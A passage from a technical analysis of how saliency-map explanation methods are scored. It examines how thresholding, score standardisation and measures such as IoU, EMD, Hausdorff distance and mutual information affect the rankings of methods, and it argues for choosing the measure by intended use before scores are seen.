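Thresholding changed the best method on two of the four datasets. With only four methods, a single swap in the ranking lowers tau by a third, so these values are rough. They still suggest that the published −0.17 overstates how much thresholding changes the ranking of methods.

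Another weakness of the rankings of references is that the study standardised the scores for each reference across the four methods, so those published scores add up to zero. A method's "best" reference is therefore the one on which it most outperforms the other three, and replacing one of those three could make a different reference the best.

The fixed threshold also keeps scores low when the reference is small. In a 224 × 224 image, the top 10% is about 5,000 pixels, while the centre marker is a disk of 13 pixels. Even a perfect explanation can't have an intersection over union above 0.003 with one marker. Standardising the scores then turns tiny differences between methods into large ones.

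### What carries over to the other measures

The size of these effects doesn't carry over to CC, SSIM, EMD or MI, but part of the reasoning does. Take the map (0,0,4,4,3,3,0,0), which has a CC of 0.73 and an EMD of 0.86 pixels from G. Keeping only its top two pixels makes it identical to G, while keeping the top four turns it into W, with a CC of 0.58 and an EMD of 1 pixel. Depending on the threshold, the same explanation can therefore look perfect or worse than it did before thresholding. MI, by contrast, is 0.81 bits for both the original map and the top two pixels, and falls to 0.31 only when the threshold merges the 3s with the 4s.

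Two of the study's continuous measures are closely related to SIM and EMD. When both maps sum to 1, continuous intersection over union equals SIM/(2 − SIM), so it ranks maps exactly as SIM does. The continuous Hausdorff distance is the average distance between the map's saliency and every pixel of the reference. This is how far saliency moves on average under a transport plan that spreads each bit of it over the whole reference. EMD is the minimum average distance over all plans, so the continuous Hausdorff distance can never be lower than EMD.

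That plan worsens EMD's bias toward the middle. In the earlier example of three equal targets 100 pixels apart, a perfect map has an average distance of 67 pixels, while a map that marks only the centre of the triangle has 58. The measure therefore ranks a map that misses every target above a perfect one. This cannot happen with EMD, because its distance for a perfect map is 0.

Karagoz and colleagues found that the pointing score was the least sensitive to the threshold and Hausdorff distance the most. They advise reporting continuous and thresholded scores together and showing how the thresholded scores change with the threshold. This is good advice for any measure applied to a thresholded map.

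Their advice to match the measure to the behaviour of the explanation is riskier. They suggest overlap measures for methods that highlight whole regions, and pointing or mass measures for methods with scattered maps or strong edges. This can help when studying one method, but in a comparison it would mean scoring each method on the measure that suits it. A radiologist who needs to see the full extent of a tumour needs a map that covers it, whichever method produced the map. Researchers comparing methods should therefore choose the measure based on the intended use, before they see the scores.
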